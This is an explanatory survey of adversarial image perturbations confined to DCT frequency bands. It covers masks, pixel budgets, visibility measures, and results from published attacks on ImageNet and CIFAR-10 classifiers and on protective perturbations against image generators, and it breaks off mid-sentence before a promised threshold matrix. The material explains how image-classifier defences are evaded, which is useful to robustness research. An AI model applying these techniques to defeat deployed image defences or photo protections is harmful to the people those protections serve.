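# Restricting adversarial image perturbations to chosen frequency bands: DCT masks, visibility and robustness

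## Image perturbations, the discrete cosine transform and frequency masks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a model fail on the altered image. A classifier may name the wrong object, for example, or an image generator may no longer be able to make a convincing fake of the person in a photograph. Researchers usually write the perturbation as δ, an array the same size as the image x, and the altered image as x + δ. Most want δ to be hard to see.

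Any image or perturbation can also be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading down to texture at the scale of single pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) calculates how much of each pattern is present. Nasir Ahmed proposed it in 1972 for compressing images, and JPEG has used it since 1992. Once the perturbation δ is written this way, its designer can allow some patterns and remove the rest, for instance by keeping only fine detail in the hope that viewers will overlook it. Whether viewers do overlook it, and how much the restriction limits the attack, depends on definitions that vary between papers.

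### Budgets and gradient steps

The budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. It most commonly applies to each pixel value separately, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. When pixel values are rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, a budget of 16/255 allows a change of 16 levels up or down. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, took this figure from a 2017 competition on attacking and defending image classifiers, and it recurs in later work. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, also set 16/255, but on pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide as 0 to 1, so their budget amounts to 8 levels.

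Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to spend the budget. It needs a loss, meaning a number that grows as the model does worse, and enough access to the model to compute how the loss responds to each pixel. One step is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sgn(∇L(x(t))) )

The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss rises. The function sgn keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1. Each step multiplies these signs by a small number α and adds the result to the image. The projection Π then moves every pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. Yang and colleagues repeat this 100 times with α = 0.005, about 0.6 of a pixel level on their scale. A single step with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and Sharma and colleagues use a variant with momentum, in which earlier gradients also influence later steps.

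Whether an attack step uses the whole gradient or only its sign depends on how the size of the step is limited. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) write each step as a search for the vector V that maximises the dot product of V with the gradient, subject to a limit α on the size of V. If the limit applies to each entry, every pixel contributes most at +α or −α, so the solution is α times the sign of the gradient. If the limit applies to the overall length of V, the solution is the gradient rescaled to length α. Rescaling a gradient that has been restricted to a frequency band keeps it in that band, but taking its sign generally introduces frequencies outside it.

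A protective perturbation uses the same method for defence. The owner of a photograph, or a service acting for the owner, adds δ before publication so that generative models cannot edit the picture or imitate the person in it. Someone else may then try to remove δ, which is called purification, by compressing, resizing or filtering the picture, or by processing it with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image step by step. Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, warn that even plain resizing or JPEG compression can remove the protection.

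### The transform

Take a square array x of N × N pixel values from one colour channel. The two-dimensional DCT (strictly, its orthonormal type II) turns it into N × N coefficients V, each of them the amount of one cosine pattern:

V(u,v) = a(u) a(v) Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i,j) cos(π(2i+1)u / 2N) cos(π(2j+1)v / 2N)

Here i and j number the pixel rows and columns from 0 to N−1, and u and v number the frequencies over the same range. The factor a(0) is √(1/N), and a(k) is √(2/N) for every other index. The inverse transform (IDCT) adds the patterns back together:

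x(i,j) = Σᵤ Σᵥ a(u) a(v) V(u,v) cos(π(2i+1)u / 2N) cos(π(2j+1)v / 2N)

The pattern at (0,0) is flat, and its coefficient is N times the average pixel value. Raising u makes the pattern alternate faster down the image, and raising v does the same across it. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) and *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) use the same normalization factors as here, √(1/N) at index 0 and √(2/N) elsewhere. Li and colleagues mistakenly reverse these factors in their printed formula and swap the pixel and frequency indices inside the cosine.

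The factors give every pattern a length of 1. Along one axis, the flat pattern has N entries of √(1/N), whose squares add up to 1. For any other index, the squared cosines add up to N/2, and multiplying by the squared factor, 2/N, gives 1. (With the factors reversed, the squared lengths would be 2 and ½.) Different patterns are also perpendicular, meaning that the products of their matching entries sum to zero. The full set of patterns therefore forms a new set of perpendicular axes for the same space. Changing to these axes doesn't change a vector's length, so the sum of squared pixel values equals the sum of squared coefficients.

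Because of this equality, a perturbation's energy, meaning its squared length, can be divided among frequency bands. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), a re-evaluation of perturbations for facial privacy, reports this division for three attacks at the same 16/255 budget. Low frequencies held 35.8% of the energy for a momentum attack and 90.8% for a variant that smooths the gradient. The paper separates frequencies with a Gaussian filter rather than by DCT index, so these percentages do not transfer to the bands defined below. The gap is still far too wide for the filter to explain, so a pixel budget barely constrains a perturbation's frequency content.

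The DCT preserves a perturbation's length but not its largest entry. Raising all 64 pixels of an 8×8 block by 16 levels raises the (0,0) coefficient by 128 and leaves the others unchanged. Changing the (1,1) coefficient by 128 shifts the block's corner pixels by almost 31 levels. A budget per coefficient therefore can't be compared directly with a budget per pixel. *DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a budget of 1 on coefficients already divided by JPEG's rounding step, which is neither larger nor smaller than a pixel budget of 16/255 in any meaningful sense.

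### Whole images and blocks

Guo et al. and Sharma et al. apply the DCT to the whole image at once. A 299 × 299 image then has 89,401 coefficients per colour channel, each controlling a pattern that spans all of it. The block DCT divides the image into small squares and transforms each separately. Deng and Karam divide a 224 × 224 image into 784 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, with 64 coefficients each, and Li et al. use 16 × 16 blocks. The total number of coefficients still equals the number of pixels.

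Changing one coefficient in a block DCT affects only the pixels in that block, so a perturbation can be strong in foliage and weak in the sky beside it. Working in blocks also matches JPEG, which uses 8×8 blocks. Blocks are less suited to gradual changes. A slow change of shade across a whole photograph is much wider than any block, so it appears mainly as differences between the blocks' (0,0) coefficients, and altering those coefficients independently leaves steps at the block edges.

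### Masking

A frequency mask M is an array of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the perturbation may change a coefficient. Masking takes the DCT of the perturbation, multiplies it entry by entry with M (the symbol is ⊙), and transforms back:

masked δ = IDCT( M ⊙ DCT(δ) )

Sharma and colleagues apply this operation to the perturbation both during and after the optimisation. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues instead take the DCT of the gradient and drop the coefficients outside the band. For a plain gradient step, the two methods give the same result, because the gradient with respect to the coefficients is the DCT of the gradient with respect to the pixels.

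The DCT of a 2×2 block of pixels can be computed by hand. With N = 2, a(0) and a(1) multiplied by their cosines both equal ±√½, so each coefficient is half of a sum of the four pixels with plus or minus signs. The (0,0) coefficient adds all four. The (0,1) coefficient subtracts the right column from the left, (1,0) subtracts the bottom row from the top, and (1,1) subtracts one diagonal from the other. Suppose the budget is 4 levels, a sign step has changed every pixel by the full 4 levels, and the mask removes only the finest pattern, the checkerboard at (1,1).

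| | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ, in pixels | 4 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| DCT(δ) | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 64 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| M ⊙ DCT(δ) | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 48 |
| Masked δ, in pixels | 2 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 48 |

Masking removed a quarter of the energy but increased one pixel from 4 to 6, which exceeds the budget. Clipping that pixel back to 4 causes a small leakage, raising the masked (1,1) coefficient from 0 to 1.

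### One scale for all the indices

The frequency that a DCT index represents depends on the size of the array. The cosine in the transform equals cos(2π · (k/2N) · (i + ½)), so index k of N completes k/(2N) cycles per pixel. Index 3 of 8 is 3/16, or 0.1875 cycles per pixel, which is one full wave every 5.3 pixels. Index 112 of 299 is 112/598, or 0.187, which is practically the same frequency. Multiplying an index by the ratio of the sizes converts it from one size to the other, so index 3 of 8 corresponds to index 3 × 299/8 ≈ 112 of 299. The highest index, N − 1, is just short of half a cycle per pixel, the frequency at which neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark.

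The conversion is exact for the cosine itself but approximate for comparing a block with a whole image, because a pattern that stops at the edge of a block also contains other frequencies. The conversion applies to the image at the size the model receives, and enlarging the image to twice that width halves every figure.

### What "low", "middle" and "high" mean

Several of the 8×8 schemes number the coefficients along a zigzag path that runs diagonal by diagonal from the flat pattern in the top left corner to the finest checkerboard in the bottom right. Maiya and colleagues split this sequence into two parts, and Qian, He and colleagues split it into three in *Appendix for LEA2*, the supplement to a paper on an attack that uses several models at once. Deng and Karam sort the coefficients by the sum of their two indices, u + v. Sharma and colleagues test several mask sizes. The entries below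 are for their 128 × 128 low band, and the other two bands are calculated from the equations in their appendix, which make all three bands keep the same number of coefficients (about 18% of the total).

| Work | Transform | Low | Middle | High | Fastest pattern along one axis in "low", cycles per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Whole image | Both indices within the first 1/4 to 1/32 of the range | | | 0.125 to 0.016 |
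| Sharma and colleagues | Whole image, N = 299 | Both indices up to 128 | Larger index from about 191 to 230 | Larger index above about 270 | 0.21 |
| Deng and Karam | 8×8 blocks | u + v from 0 to 3 | u + v from 4 to 10 | u + v from 11 to 14 | 0.19 |
| Qian and colleagues | 8×8 blocks | Zigzag 0–9 | Zigzag 10–35 | Zigzag 36–63 | 0.19 |
| Maiya and colleagues | 8×8 blocks | Zigzag 0–32 | | Zigzag 33–63 | 0.44 |
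| Yang and colleagues | Square patches | | | Both indices in the upper half | |

Papers differ in which frequencies they label "low" or "middle". The coefficient (3,3) of an 8×8 block has indices that sum to 6 and a zigzag number of 24, so Deng and Karam, like Qian and colleagues, class it as "middle", while Maiya and colleagues class it as "low". On a 299-pixel image it corresponds to (112,112), which is "low" for Sharma and colleagues but outside even the widest low band of Guo and colleagues. A result such as "low-frequency perturbations work best" can therefore hold in one paper and fail in another without any real conflict between their findings.

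Definitions of "high" also differ. Deng and Karam's "high" band contains 10 of the 64 coefficients and Qian and colleagues' contains 28, although their "low" bands are identical. Maiya and colleagues' boundary runs through the middle of a diagonal, so the fastest horizontal alternation, (0,7), is number 28 and "low", while the same pattern turned on its side, (7,0), is number 35 and "high". Sharma and colleagues' three bands omit indices from 129 to about 190 and from about 231 to 270.

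Yang and colleagues reward high-frequency content in the purifying model's output instead of masking δ, which encourages a band without enforcing it. Some other methods have no DCT band. Li and colleagues draw a random mask that opens about half of all coefficients, whatever their frequency. The attack in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) discourages low-frequency changes and, according to *DASH* (2026), separates the frequencies with a wavelet transform, which uses short localised waves in place of cosines. Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda of Doshisha University fit the noise to each image's spectrum instead of using a fixed band.

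### Measuring how visible a change is

A pixel budget of 16 levels allows the same change whether the image region is smooth sky or gravel, and whether the perturbation is a broad blotch or fine grain. People see some of these changes more easily than others because the eye's sensitivity varies with frequency. At 16/255, Sharma and colleagues judged unrestricted perturbations imperceptible but could plainly see those confined to their 128 × 128 low-frequency band or a smaller one. They judged example images by eye and did not test a panel of viewers, though the difference was large enough for them to question the budget as a measure of distortion.

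Papers therefore report other measures alongside the budget, and four of them recur.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE) decibels, where MSE is the mean squared change per pixel value. A higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original, and a budget of 16 levels guarantees at least 24 decibels. Because the DCT preserves squared length, PSNR depends only on the total energy of δ. Moving all of that energy from fine grain to broad blotches leaves the PSNR unchanged, so PSNR alone cannot be used to compare frequency bands.

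The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and again higher is better. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between their internal features. A lower LPIPS score means the images are more alike, according to *SRAP* (2026), a work on protecting faces from face-swapping software. Fréchet inception distance (FID) also uses network features, but it compares the statistics of two sets of images and does not score single images. A lower FID means the sets are more alike.

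Researchers who aim to spoil a generator's output apply the same measures to the generated images but want the opposite result, so a high FID between edits of an original photograph and edits of its protected version counts as success.

Bala and colleagues found that perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility. They ran four existing protective methods at 16/255 on a benchmark of 150 images and compared the protected pictures with the originals. LPIPS ranged from 0.284 to 0.362, FID from 58 to 149, and human ratings, where higher is better, from 2.12 to 3.96. These measures also disagreed with each other. Two of the methods, Mist and SDS(−), had almost the same SSIM (0.730 and 0.728), but people rated them 2.12 and 3.65. Mist had a much better FID than a third method, AdvDM, but a slightly worse LPIPS and a lower human rating.

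The choice of network inside LPIPS can change how methods rank. Yang and colleagues compared five protective methods on celebrity portraits under the same perturbation budget. With AlexNet features, images protected by their own method, AntiPure, were closest to the originals, at a distance of 0.139 against 0.147 for Mist. With VGG features, Mist was closer than AntiPure, at 0.276 against 0.284.

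*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) responds to such conflicts by reporting nine measures, and warns that FID is sensitive to sample size and preprocessing when the set of adversarial images is small. A benchmark of 150 images is small enough for this warning to apply. Human ratings, when available, deserve more weight than any of the computed measures. Without them, a claim that one band is less visible than another is safer if SSIM and LPIPS both support it at a similar PSNR.

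## Low, middle, high and random masks compared on ImageNet classifiers

Interest in low-frequency masks began with black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot compute gradients and can only query a classifier by submitting an image and reading its answer. In 2018, fooling a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could take 10,000 to 100,000 queries. Guo and colleagues proposed searching only among low-frequency changes, and the success of this approach led to a more careful comparison of frequency bands a year later.

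### Searching with fewer queries

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attack without gradients tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, but with this many values very few do. Guo and colleagues reasoned that most of the recognisable content in photographs is in low frequencies, which is why JPEG can discard so much of the rest. Networks trained on photographs probably respond most to the same frequencies. A random low-frequency change should then alter the classification more often than an unrestricted random change of the same length.

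To sample such a change, they choose a ratio r. For each colour channel, they then fill the top-left rd × rd corner of a d × d array of DCT coefficients with random numbers, set the rest to zero and apply the inverse DCT. With d = 224 and r = 1/8, the corner is 28 × 28, which gives 2,352 coefficients over three channels, or 1/64 of the total.

They first added this noise, without any search, to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested a standard ResNet-50 classifier on them. For noise of a given length, r near 1/8 changed the classifier's prediction most often, and unrestricted noise did so least often.

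Restricting the search to low frequencies also reduced the number of queries that two existing attacks needed. The boundary attack starts from random noise that the classifier doesn't give the original photograph's label. It moves the noise towards the photograph in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores that label. Low-frequency steps cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128, counted until the mean squared change fell below 0.001 on a 0–1 scale (a PSNR of 30 decibels). The other attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient from the classifier's output on many randomly altered copies of the image. Guo and colleagues used it to force a particular wrong label, and the low-frequency restriction cut the median from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

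When the attacker has the gradient, the restriction makes the attack need larger changes or fail more often. Guo and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest successful change. With r = 1/8, it still fooled ResNet-50 every time, but the mean squared change was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack (6.94 × 10⁻⁵ against 2.78 × 10⁻⁵). With r = 1/32, which leaves 147 coefficients, it succeeded on only 56% of images.

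These query counts are now outdated, but researchers still use the restriction. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) search the same 2,352 coefficients. Their NES attack fooled ResNet-50 on 91.8% of images, with perturbations a quarter as long as Guo and colleagues allowed for the boundary attack. *AdvSplat* (2026) changes only the low-frequency corner of each DCT block so that it needs fewer queries to attack models that reconstruct 3D scenes.

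Other recent attacks choose their directions differently. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) confines its random search to a low-rank subspace, made up of combinations of a small number of patterns. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, replace the fixed mask with weights. When they added noise to one block-DCT frequency at a time on 1,000 ImageNet images, the classifier's loss rose most at low frequencies, and the effect declined unevenly towards high ones. They therefore weight each frequency in their starting noise in proportion to how much its coefficient varies within the photograph. On ResNet-50, this noise changed the label at an average length of 28.9, compared with 49.4 for Gaussian noise.

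### Four masks of equal size

Lowering r leaves fewer coefficients to search and also removes the high frequencies. To test which of these makes low-frequency perturbations effective, Sharma and colleagues built four masks that keep the same number of coefficients but take them from different parts of the spectrum. If the smaller search were the whole explanation, all four masks should work about equally well.

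Each mask keeps about n² of the d² coefficients in a colour channel, where n sets the mask's size. The ImageNet images are d = 299 pixels wide, so n = 128 keeps 16,384 of 89,401 coefficients, or 18.3%. With indices numbered from 1, the masks are as follows.

- The low mask keeps the corner where both indices are at most 128.
- The high mask removes a larger corner of side k and keeps everything outside it. Setting d² − k² = n² gives k = √(89,401 − 16,384) ≈ 270, so about the outer 29 rows and 29 columns remain. A coefficient there needs a high index in only one direction. Fine vertical stripes that don't vary at all from top to bottom still count as high.
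- The middle mask removes equal numbers of coefficients below and above its band, about 36,508 each. The inner edge is at √36,508 ≈ 191 and the outer edge at √(89,401 − 36,508) ≈ 230.
- The random mask picks 29 rows and 29 columns at random and keeps everything in them. On average it keeps about 18% of any region, including some 3,000 of the 16,384 coefficients in the low corner. Sharma and colleagues average its results over three draws.

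They also tested n = 256, 64 and 32. The same equations give these bands, where each range refers to the larger of a coefficient's two indices:

| n | Coefficients kept | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 73.3% | 1–256 | 110–278 | 155–299 |
| 128 | 18.3% | 1–128 | 192–230 | 271–299 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 1–64 | 207–216 | 293–299 |
| 32 | 1.1% | 1–32 | about 211–213 | 298–299 |

At n = 256, the low and middle masks share more than 80% of their coefficients, so that size is of little use for comparing them. At n = 128 and below, the low, middle and high bands don't overlap.

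Sharma and colleagues mask during the attack, so each step improves the version of the image that the classifier will receive. They don't describe how they bring pixels back within the budget after the final masking, or report how much energy each band's perturbations contain. The comparison therefore uses the same number of coefficients and the same nominal budget for each mask, but the finished perturbations may differ in strength.

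### The competition defences

The test images, defences and 16/255 budget came from the 2017 competition, which Google Brain organised for the NIPS conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the final round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks (any wrong label counts) and 65 targeted ones (the classifier must give a chosen wrong label). The attacks could not query the defences.

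Each of the top four defences processed the image before passing it to a group of classifiers. All four groups included the same network, here called EnsAdv, which came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial images, and the ensemble version also uses images made against several other networks. Sharma and colleagues placed each preprocessing step in front of EnsAdv alone. The scores below are for the full competition entries.

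| Place | Preprocessing | Correct answers, all attacks | Correct answers, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained denoising network | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Shear, shift, zoom and rotation | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | Median smoothing | 91.2% | 29.2% |

The gap between the last two columns shows how much the entries' results depended on the attack. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues included NASNet, a strong classifier with ordinary training and no defence.

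Their attack was the momentum method that had won both attack tracks of the competition. Each step updates a running total g of the gradients:

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Dividing by it puts every step's gradient on the same scale, and μ sets how much earlier gradients count. The perturbation then moves by the sign of g. Accumulating gradients in g steadies the direction of the attack, which makes the result less specific to one network and more likely to fool others.

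Sharma and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 images from the competition's development set. Untargeted attacks had a budget of 16/255 and ran for 1 or 10 steps. Targeted attacks are much harder with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so they had a budget of 32/255 and ran for 10 steps.

### Low masks against the other masks and against no mask

Attacks succeeded more often with the low mask than with the middle, high or random masks in every setting, even though the random mask contains some low frequencies. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, produced the same trends as the low mask. The presence of low frequencies, not the number of coefficients, can therefore explain the result.

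The low mask also beat the unrestricted attack on some targets, but not on others. In the table, a "white-box" attacker uses the target's own gradients, a "grey-box" attacker uses the gradients of EnsAdv but ignores the preprocessing in front of it, and a "transfer" attacker uses only other networks.

| Setting | Low mask compared with no mask |
|---|---|
| White-box, NASNet | Worse |
| White-box, EnsAdv, untargeted, 1 step | Better |
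| White-box, EnsAdv, untargeted, 10 steps | No gain, similar success |
| White-box, EnsAdv, targeted, 10 steps | Better |
| Grey-box, four preprocessors on EnsAdv | Better by a wide margin |
| Transfer to EnsAdv and the four defences, untargeted | Much better |
| Transfer to EnsAdv and the four defences, targeted | No success with the mask either |
| Transfer between undefended networks | No gain |

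The unrestricted, untargeted attack already succeeds consistently against EnsAdv with ten steps, so removing coefficients can only weaken it. The mask helps when the attack has few steps or a hard task. Low-frequency perturbations made for EnsAdv succeeded as often with the winning denoiser in place as without it, even when the attack had to produce a specific label out of 1,000.

The low mask worked about equally well against defended and undefended networks. It beat the unrestricted attack on defended networks because the unrestricted attack did much worse there. Sharma and colleagues infer that the defences reduced vulnerability mainly outside the low band. Adversarial training may rarely have produced low-frequency examples, or robustness in that band may be harder to achieve. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

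They also conclude that the defences rely on adversarial perturbations being high-frequency, which is probably too simple. Kurakin and colleagues note that perturbations look like high-frequency noise to people, but that blurring them often reveals a substantial low-frequency part. The momentum attack measured in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* also had over a third of its energy in low frequencies. A safer conclusion is that the defences worked against perturbations spread over many frequencies and failed against those concentrated in the low band.

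### Why the same band helps one attacker and hinders another

Guo and colleagues found a large gain on an undefended network, whereas Sharma and colleagues found none. The two results are compatible because Guo and colleagues' black-box attacks had to find good directions by trial and error, while Sharma and colleagues' attack could compute them.

A theorem by Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, makes the difference precise. They consider an attacker who estimates the gradient from B queries, testing random directions within a chosen space of k dimensions. The accuracy of the estimate is the cosine of its angle to the true gradient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. For very small test steps, the expected accuracy is

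c · ρ · √(B/k)

where c is a constant between 2/π and 1, and ρ is the length of the part of the gradient inside the chosen space, divided by the gradient's full length. Searching fewer dimensions makes √(B/k) larger but usually makes ρ smaller.

With 100 queries and all 150,528 dimensions, ρ is 1 and the accuracy is about 0.02. In a randomly chosen space with fewer dimensions, k, ρ shrinks to about √(k/150,528). This cancels the benefit of the smaller k, so the accuracy stays at about 0.02. In one of the paper's experiments, a well-chosen space with 1/16 of the dimensions had ρ = 0.5. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 0.04, twice the unrestricted figure, although the paper gives 0.06.

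A smaller search space helps a black-box attacker only if it retains enough of the gradient, as the low-frequency space does. On ImageNet, with a limit of 5,000 queries and a mean squared change of at most 0.001, the low-frequency attack succeeded on 42% of image pairs, compared with 16% for the unrestricted attack. Smooth perturbations made by enlarging a small random image did almost as well, at 40%, so the benefit is not specific to the DCT.

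An attacker with the exact gradient has no estimation error to reduce, so a mask only limits the available perturbations, unless a defence has already made the removed frequencies less useful.

### Defences that no longer hold

All four preprocessors are obsolete as protection against an attacker who knows about them, and the evidence for this predates Sharma and colleagues' paper.

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) applied ordinary PGD, without a frequency mask, to the winning denoiser and its classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the competition's maximum. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) broke random resizing and padding by averaging the gradient over many random draws. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of about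 8/255, whereas the strongest attack tried by the defense's designers had left it at 32.8%.

The same averaging defeated a defence based on cropping and rescaling. The third-place defence uses similar transformations, so it should offer no better protection, although Athalye and colleagues did not test it. Median smoothing belongs to a family of filters that, according to Kurakin and colleagues, fail once the attacker accounts for them. EnsAdv cannot be called robust either, since ten unrestricted steps consistently fool it.

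Sharma and colleagues' grey-box result is still informative because concentrating the perturbation in low frequencies was enough to get past the preprocessing, even though they had not adapted their attack to it.

### The result on CIFAR-10

Athalye and colleagues did find one defence that kept much of its accuracy. It was a network trained on PGD examples for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, and it still classified 47% of images correctly at about 8/255. Sharma and colleagues attacked the same kind of network at 8/255, with 10 steps and 1,000 test images, and found that low masks only hurt the attack:

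| n (d = 32) | Coefficients kept | Success, white-box | Success, transfer from an adversarially trained network | Success, transfer from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no mask) | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 56.3% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 25.0% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The network misclassifies 12.9% of unaltered test images, so the attack has almost no effect in the last column. In the white-box column, the success rate halves as the mask shrinks to 4 × 4, but with those 16 coefficients per channel it is still well above 12.9%.

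Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results to image size, arguing that CIFAR-10's small images lack a rich range of frequencies. Converting the masks to a common scale supports part of this argument. An index of 4 out of 32 corresponds to about 37 out of 299, so the smallest CIFAR-10 mask covers roughly the same frequencies as an ImageNet mask with n = 37. But the ImageNet mask would hold about 1,370 coefficients per channel, compared with 16 for the CIFAR-10 mask.

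The experiment also used a different defence. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on multi-step PGD examples and EnsAdv on a different mix of attacks, so better training could explain some or all of the difference. Later comparisons across datasets address this more directly.

### Low-frequency changes at full budget are visible

At 16/255, Sharma and colleagues could see the perturbations with n = 128 or less. These did not change what a picture seemed to show; a standing woman, for example, still looked like one. But someone might notice them by comparing the image with the original or just by looking at a smooth area, so a low mask alone does not hide a perturbation.

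Guo and colleagues, by contrast, described their low-frequency Carlini–Wagner perturbations as imperceptible, probably because they were weaker. At r = 1/8, they changed pixel values by about 2 levels out of 255 (root mean square), whereas Sharma and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16.

This difference is also relevant to a defence that Sharma and colleagues suggest. They argue that if low-frequency perturbations are visible, a classifier that relies on low frequencies might resist invisible perturbations without the heavy computation of adversarial training. Guo and colleagues' result counts against this, because their 2-level perturbations were entirely low-frequency and fooled an undefended ResNet-50 every time.

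Sharma and colleagues showed that low-frequency perturbations defeat the competition defences on ImageNet, but they tested only strengths of 16/255 and 32/255, at which people can see these perturbations. They did not test whether the advantage holds at imperceptible strengths.

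## A visibility limit for each frequency: frequency-tuned universal perturbations

Deng and Karam give each DCT coefficient its own limit, taken from a model of human vision, whereas most attacks use one budget for every pixel. The limit is smaller for patterns that people see more easily. This makes it possible to find which band harms a classifier most at roughly equal visibility. The four-mask experiment compared the bands at an equal pixel budget and gave a different answer.

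### Contrast sensitivity

Vision researchers usually measure visibility with gratings, which are soft light and dark stripes on a plain grey background. They reduce the contrast of the stripes until the viewer can barely detect them. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold contrast, so a viewer with a threshold of 0.5% has a sensitivity of 200.

The frequency of a grating is its number of cycles (each one light and one dark stripe) per degree of the viewer's field of view. On a screen 60 cm away, one degree covers about 1 cm. Moving closer spreads the same stripes over more degrees, which lowers their frequency.

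Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart*, measured the contrast thresholds of 96 adults and 74 children at seven frequencies from 0.5 to 30 cycles per degree. Contrast sensitivity plotted against frequency looks roughly like an upside-down U. People see middle frequencies best and need more contrast to notice broad, gradual shading. At high frequencies, sensitivity falls until people can't see even full-contrast stripes.

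The peak of the curve has no fixed position. In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) had to include brightness, colour, pattern size and distance from the point of gaze, as well as frequency, to explain 18 sets of measurements with one model. The eye's "middling" frequencies also differ from the "middle" band of a frequency mask, which depends only on DCT indices, so comparing the two requires a viewing distance and a pixel size.

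### The threshold model

Deng and Karam use a model that Albert Ahumada and Heidi Peterson published in 1992 to help choose how coarsely JPEG rounds each coefficient. It gives the smallest noticeable change in the coefficient at (u,v) as

t(u,v) = 255 · T(u,v) / ( 2 · a(u) · a(v) · (Lmax − Lmin) )

T is the threshold as a change in luminance, the light coming from the screen, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Lmax and Lmin are the screen's highest and lowest luminance, which Deng and Karam set to 175 and 0. Multiplying T by 255 and dividing by Lmax − Lmin converts it to grey levels. T covers the full swing of the wave, from its darkest to its brightest point, so dividing by 2 gives the amplitude. Dividing by the DCT's normalization factors, a(u) and a(v), converts the amplitude into a coefficient.

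The threshold T follows a parabola on logarithmic axes:

log₁₀ T(u,v) = log₁₀( Tmin / (r + (1 − r) cos²θ) ) + K · ( log₁₀ f(u,v) − log₁₀ fmin )²

The threshold is lowest near the frequency fmin and rises on both sides, forming a U.

- **Frequency, f.** This is √(u² + v²) / (16w), where w is the width of a pixel in degrees. A screen with 80 pixels per inch, viewed from 60 cm, has w = 0.0303. Each step along one axis then adds 2.06 cycles per degree, and (7,7) is at 20.4.
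- **Background luminance, L.** The perturbation has to work on any photograph, so Deng and Karam assume a mid-grey background. A pixel value of 128 gives 128 × 175/255 = 87.8 cd/m².
- **Lowest threshold, Tmin.** Except on very dark backgrounds, this is L/94.7, or 0.93 cd/m² here. Brighter backgrounds hide larger changes.
- **Most visible frequency, fmin.** This is 6.78 · (L/300)^0.182, or 5.4 cycles per degree.
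- **Steepness, K.** This is 3.125 · (L/300)^0.0706, or 2.87.
- **Orientation, θ.** A DCT pattern with two non-zero indices is the sum of two sets of slanting stripes that cross at an angle θ, where sin θ = 2uv/(u² + v²). As Ahumada, Watson and Peterson explain in a 1993 version of the model, the eye adds the two sets together imperfectly. With r = 0.7, this raises the threshold by up to 43%, when u = v.

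The flat pattern at (0,0) has a frequency of zero, which has no logarithm, so it borrows its luminance threshold from (0,1).

The coefficient (1,3) has a frequency of 6.5 cycles per degree, slightly above the most visible frequency, which raises the threshold by 4%. The orientation term raises it by another 12%. T is therefore 0.93 × 1.04 × 1.12, or about 1.085 cd/m². With a(1) · a(3) = 1/4, the formula gives t = 255 × 1.085 / (2 × 0.25 × 175) = 3.16.

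In their main experiments, Deng and Karam double every threshold. The limit for (1,3) becomes 6.32. Rounded to one decimal place, with u numbering the rows and v the columns, the full matrix is:

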